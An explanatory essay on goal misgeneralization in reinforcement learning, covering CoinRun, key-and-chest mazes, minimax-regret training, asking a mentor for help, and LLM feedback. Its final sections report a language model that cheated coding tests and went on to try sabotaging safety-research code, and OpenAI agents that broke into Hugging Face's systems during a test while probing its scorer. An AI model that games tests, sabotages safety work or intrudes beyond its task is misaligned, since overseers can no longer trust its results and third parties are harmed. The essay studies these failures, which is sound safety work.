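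Some users would ask for the kind of overly agreeable model that OpenAI withdrew. A person in distress might raise the weight on agreement because the answers feel better, even if those answers encourage a harmful decision. Developers could let users adjust the weights on length and tone but not those on safety and honesty, which developers would then have to set themselves.

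## Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, because a proxy goal may earn as much reward in training as the intended one.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known case is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else affects the score. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn general skills, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested it with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the hazards to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

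The reward for the coin was the same in training and in the test, but the agent scored badly on it in the test. An agent exploiting a faulty reward would have scored well on that reward.

It is less clear whether the agent ignored the coin entirely, but any attraction to it was weak. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible.

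"Run to the end" could also mean either moving right or reaching the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "move right". But its critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Adding a coin to the image did not detectably change those values. Two parts of the same agent had learned different proxy goals, neither of which was to get the coin. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have been wrong.

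The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and raising that share reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' version, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. Small variations in the coin's position therefore helped more than training on 100,000 different layouts.

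### Too many keys

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

If a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests, every key will open a chest, so an agent can do well by hunting for keys and opening the chests it comes across. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, five of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

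Keys are a means to an end, like ammunition in Doom, and their value depends on how scarce they are. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they come up more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from. A designer could have predicted this particular mistake, since the reward obviously depends on keys.

Other mistakes are harder to predict. In a third experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so the agent's preference for yellow came from the inductive biases of the learning method.

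### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had evidence that it was doing badly. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each incorrect one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

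Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing reward, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An incompetent agent would usually have scored about zero with the misleading partner, so the agent's skill at following made the result worse.

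The reward was correct throughout and depended only on the spheres, not on whether the agent followed its partner. But in training, following the partner had been almost the same as visiting the right spheres.

Explicit goal weights can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices, using weights on cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The table scores one past choice under two sets of weights, then a new choice with invented figures.

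| Flight (cost, stops, night) | Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Past: chosen (7, 0, 1) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: rejected (4, 1, 1) | −12 | 1 |
| Past: rejected (8, 1, 0) | −13 | 3 |
| New: cheap daytime flight (4, 0, 0) | −4 | 4 |
| New: expensive night flight (9, 0, 1) | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights fit Alice's past choice, because she took the only non-stop flight. They lead to different choices when every flight is non-stop, and the assistant then books the flight she would like least. Alice could at least read the weights and see that the assistant had concluded she enjoys paying more, whereas the coin agent had no list of weights to inspect.

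### How a proxy can pass training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain mathematically why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to discourage a proxy goal. They classify levels by whether each one can expose a particular proxy. In a proxy-distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do clearly worse than it could on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy is also perfect for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage the proxy.

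For example, suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 990 of them and elsewhere in the other 10. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, and one that goes to the cheese averages 1. If training stops at any policy within 1% of the best possible score, it can stop at the corner policy. Suppose the mouse is then used in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner 95% of the time.

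| Policy | Average score in training | Average score in use | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

A policy's regret in a level is the best expected score that any policy could get there, minus its own expected score. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in each maze where the cheese is outside the corner, but these mazes are so rare in training that its average regret is only 0.01. A program that chose the mazes with the highest regret would pick these, and training on them would no longer reward going to the corner.

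The first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. The theorem assumes scores between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy passes training but pursues the proxy perfectly in use. Its true score in use falls short of the best possible by more than the share of distinguishing levels in use multiplied by the minimum loss that defines such a level. This shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goals are easier to learn with the method used, which the theorem doesn't cover.

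The second theorem covers training that minimises the worst regret over all possible mixes of levels, known as minimax expected regret. If a policy is within a given tolerance of the best result on this measure, its true score in use is within the same tolerance of the best possible. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training mix, provided that the program can choose them.

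The guarantee holds because a policy's regret in use can't exceed its worst regret over all mixes of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst regret is zero. Training to within 1% of that limit therefore leaves at most 1% regret anywhere. If the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker.

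Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest would not work as well. In the experiments below, around 80% of the mazes chosen this way were unsolvable for most training mixes, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score in such a maze, so its regret is zero and a program that selects high-regret levels skips it.

### What the maze experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The first was the corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so "go to the dish" was a proxy goal. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

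Standard training drew levels at random from the mix. The regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 levels, repeatedly replaced low-regret levels with higher-regret ones, and trained the agent on levels from the store. One version could only reuse levels drawn from the original mix. Another also made small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and kept the altered levels that had high regret.

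Both versions required the best possible score in each level. In some runs, a program calculated it exactly. In others, the training method used the agent's best score so far in that level as an estimate.

| Maze | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some below that |
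| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | More robust than standard training at small shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Level editing worked well with exact regret but did worse than standard training with estimated regret |

With exact regret, the level-editing version was highly robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. In the dish maze, an agent given 1.5 billion steps of standard training was still less robust at the smallest shares than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

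The failure with keys and chests came from the regret estimates. An agent that overvalues keys rarely opens many chests in a level where chests are scarce. Suppose it could open three but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. The estimate then gives no reason to keep the level in training. Because the agent is bad at the intended goal, the estimate fails to show that it is pursuing a different one.

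Calculating regret exactly avoids this, but the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in every level. Designers of a household robot have no similar way to calculate how best to tidy a kitchen.

The regret-based methods also needed some distinguishing levels to find. When there were none, reusing old levels couldn't help. Level editing could solve the problem if the edits could move the cheese, but then a designer had in effect decided that the cheese's position might matter.

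The experiments don't show how common the failure is in ordinary training. The dish maze encouraged it by design, since the dish appeared in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When both appeared in one layer, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares. The coin agent also needed random coins in only 2% of its levels, so designers have no general threshold to rely on.

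### The reward must be right in the rare levels

All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that a reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Inverse reward design addresses that problem.

Suppose the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese was always there when they tested it. A policy of going to the corner would then have zero regret in every maze. Regret measures only how far a policy falls short of the best possible score on the reward as written, so regret-based training would not correct this policy, however many mazes it searched.

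Designers are also likely to have thought least about the rare levels. In the Lavaland example, lava has a weight of 0, so training on high-regret levels that contain lava would teach the robot to drive straight across it. The method therefore suits cases where designers can recognise success in any situation but can't foresee which situations will matter.

### What this implies for goal networks

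The reasoning of Abdel Sadek and colleagues seems to apply to goal networks, though they don't discuss them. A goal network passes its search or training if its average outer score is high. If 1% of games begin in an unusual situation, a network could choose bad weights in those games and lose very little on average.

The evolved Doom networks would have been especially exposed to this because the search tested each network in only eight games. A situation that arises in one game in 100 has about an 8% chance of appearing in eight games, so a network that mishandles it would go unpenalized in roughly 92% of tests.

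In the version without ammunition, the designers could have found out whether the weight on ammunition was dangerous only by adding games in which ammunition lay beside monsters. More games of the same kind would not have shown this.

They could then select games by regret, keeping those in which the network falls furthest short of the best score that any weights could achieve with the frozen predictor. If they compared the network with a perfect player instead, the search would keep returning to games that the predictor can't handle under any weights, and on which the network therefore can't improve.

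The result would still depend on the outer score. In the survival experiment, an agent that never called for help would have had no regret.

### Asking for help

Designers may not be able to create the distinguishing situations in advance. An agent could instead notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask someone what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent that had learned to run to the end of CoinRun levels. Whenever it asked for help, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose its next action.

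At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It did better with help than without it under all five measures of uncertainty, with no significant difference between them. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin in an unfamiliar place.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help, which worked better. Asking at random moments did about as well as using this program, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. Random requests probably helped because some came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

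The researchers trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels, to see how much better the timing could be. Both did far better than random asking. The system that was given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that was given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

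This suggests that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. If so, the agent could not detect that the coin had moved. An agent that discards everything irrelevant to its training reward may also discard the signs that its goal is wrong.

Help was easier to get in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the expert was always available and asking carried no penalty. Trinh and colleagues did, however, compare methods at equal rates of asking. Even so, asking at random requires no insight into what might go wrong, so it is a useful baseline for more sophisticated methods.

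### Feedback from a language model

Another option is to use a language model to check for the ambiguity. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, where the cheese always lay within a region in the upper right-hand corner. They paused training partway through and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and examples of the agent's routes. In 80% of their queries, its output included the possibility that the agent was learning the cheese's location instead of seeking the cheese.

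They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare about 1,800 pairs of routes. They trained a reward model on its choices and used this new reward to finish training the agent in the original mazes. For seven sizes of the cheese region, the agent generalised better than one trained on the original reward, and for three others it did about equally well.

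The gain was largest when the region was of intermediate size, and there was no gain when the cheese was always in the same place. In that case, the cheese and the corner coincided throughout the agent's remaining training, so even a reward that distinguished them could not have corrected the agent. Changing how the agent is rewarded therefore does not remove the need for training levels where the cheese and the corner are in different places.

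The language model correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of cases, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. This is encouraging for tasks where checking is easier than doing. However, the researchers already knew which ambiguity mattered. GPT-4 Turbo also listed many other possible problems, such as larger mazes and moving walls, but the researchers acted only on the one they had set out to study.

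### How strong is the evidence?

Most of these failures happened in small games, and in most cases the researchers had set up the conditions to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such examples provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, calls the examples of goal misgeneralization "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". The weak evidence could mean that the problem won't affect real systems, or that it will appear only when systems pursue goals more consistently than they did in 2023. She finds much stronger evidence for misspecified goals, including more than 70 recorded examples in AI systems and some in deployed products. One health-screening program used the cost of patients' care to predict their need for it. Because less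 money had been spent on Black patients, the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

Shah and colleagues' two language model examples support her description. In one, DeepMind's Gopher model was given ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknown values. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it replied with a question about the value of 6. This was plainly unintended but harmless. In the other, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied that goal to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the feedback may have rewarded such advice directly.

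Later evidence is more serious, though it concerns a mixture of both problems. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a language model that had read about ways to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers then trained it on real coding tasks whose automatic tests it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and also began misbehaving in ways the tests had never rewarded, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research. When its instructions presented cheating as acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

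The cheating shows a misspecified reward, because the tests gave credit for solutions that nobody wanted. Its spread to sabotage is a failure of generalisation, since no test rewarded sabotage. The case doesn't cleanly fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback in training. The effect of the instructions suggests that the model learned something broader from the cheating than how to pass tests, and that what it learned depended on how the task was described. The researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating, so this study doesn't show how often the problem arises on its own either. But the tasks came from a company's actual training, which partly answers the complaint about toy settings.

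In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers.

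The agents competently pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, and their behaviour affected a real company. METR's conclusion does not establish why they had that goal. If their training rewarded high scores obtained by exploiting scorers, the reward was misspecified. If the reward was sound, but studying the scorer had usually gone along with doing the task well, the goal was misgeneralized. The agents' interest in the scorer fits a misspecified reward somewhat better, because one would expect it from training that rewarded high scores however the agents got them. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing what the agents were rewarded for.

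Hadshar's objection that the examples are harmless is therefore out of date for unintended goals in general, but her objection that they are open to interpretation still holds for goal misgeneralization. What designers should do depends on whether the reward is correct. More varied training would have helped the coin agent, because its reward was right wherever the coin lay. If a model's tests reward cheating, searching for high-regret tasks could make matters worse, because an honest solution would show regret wherever cheating scores higher.
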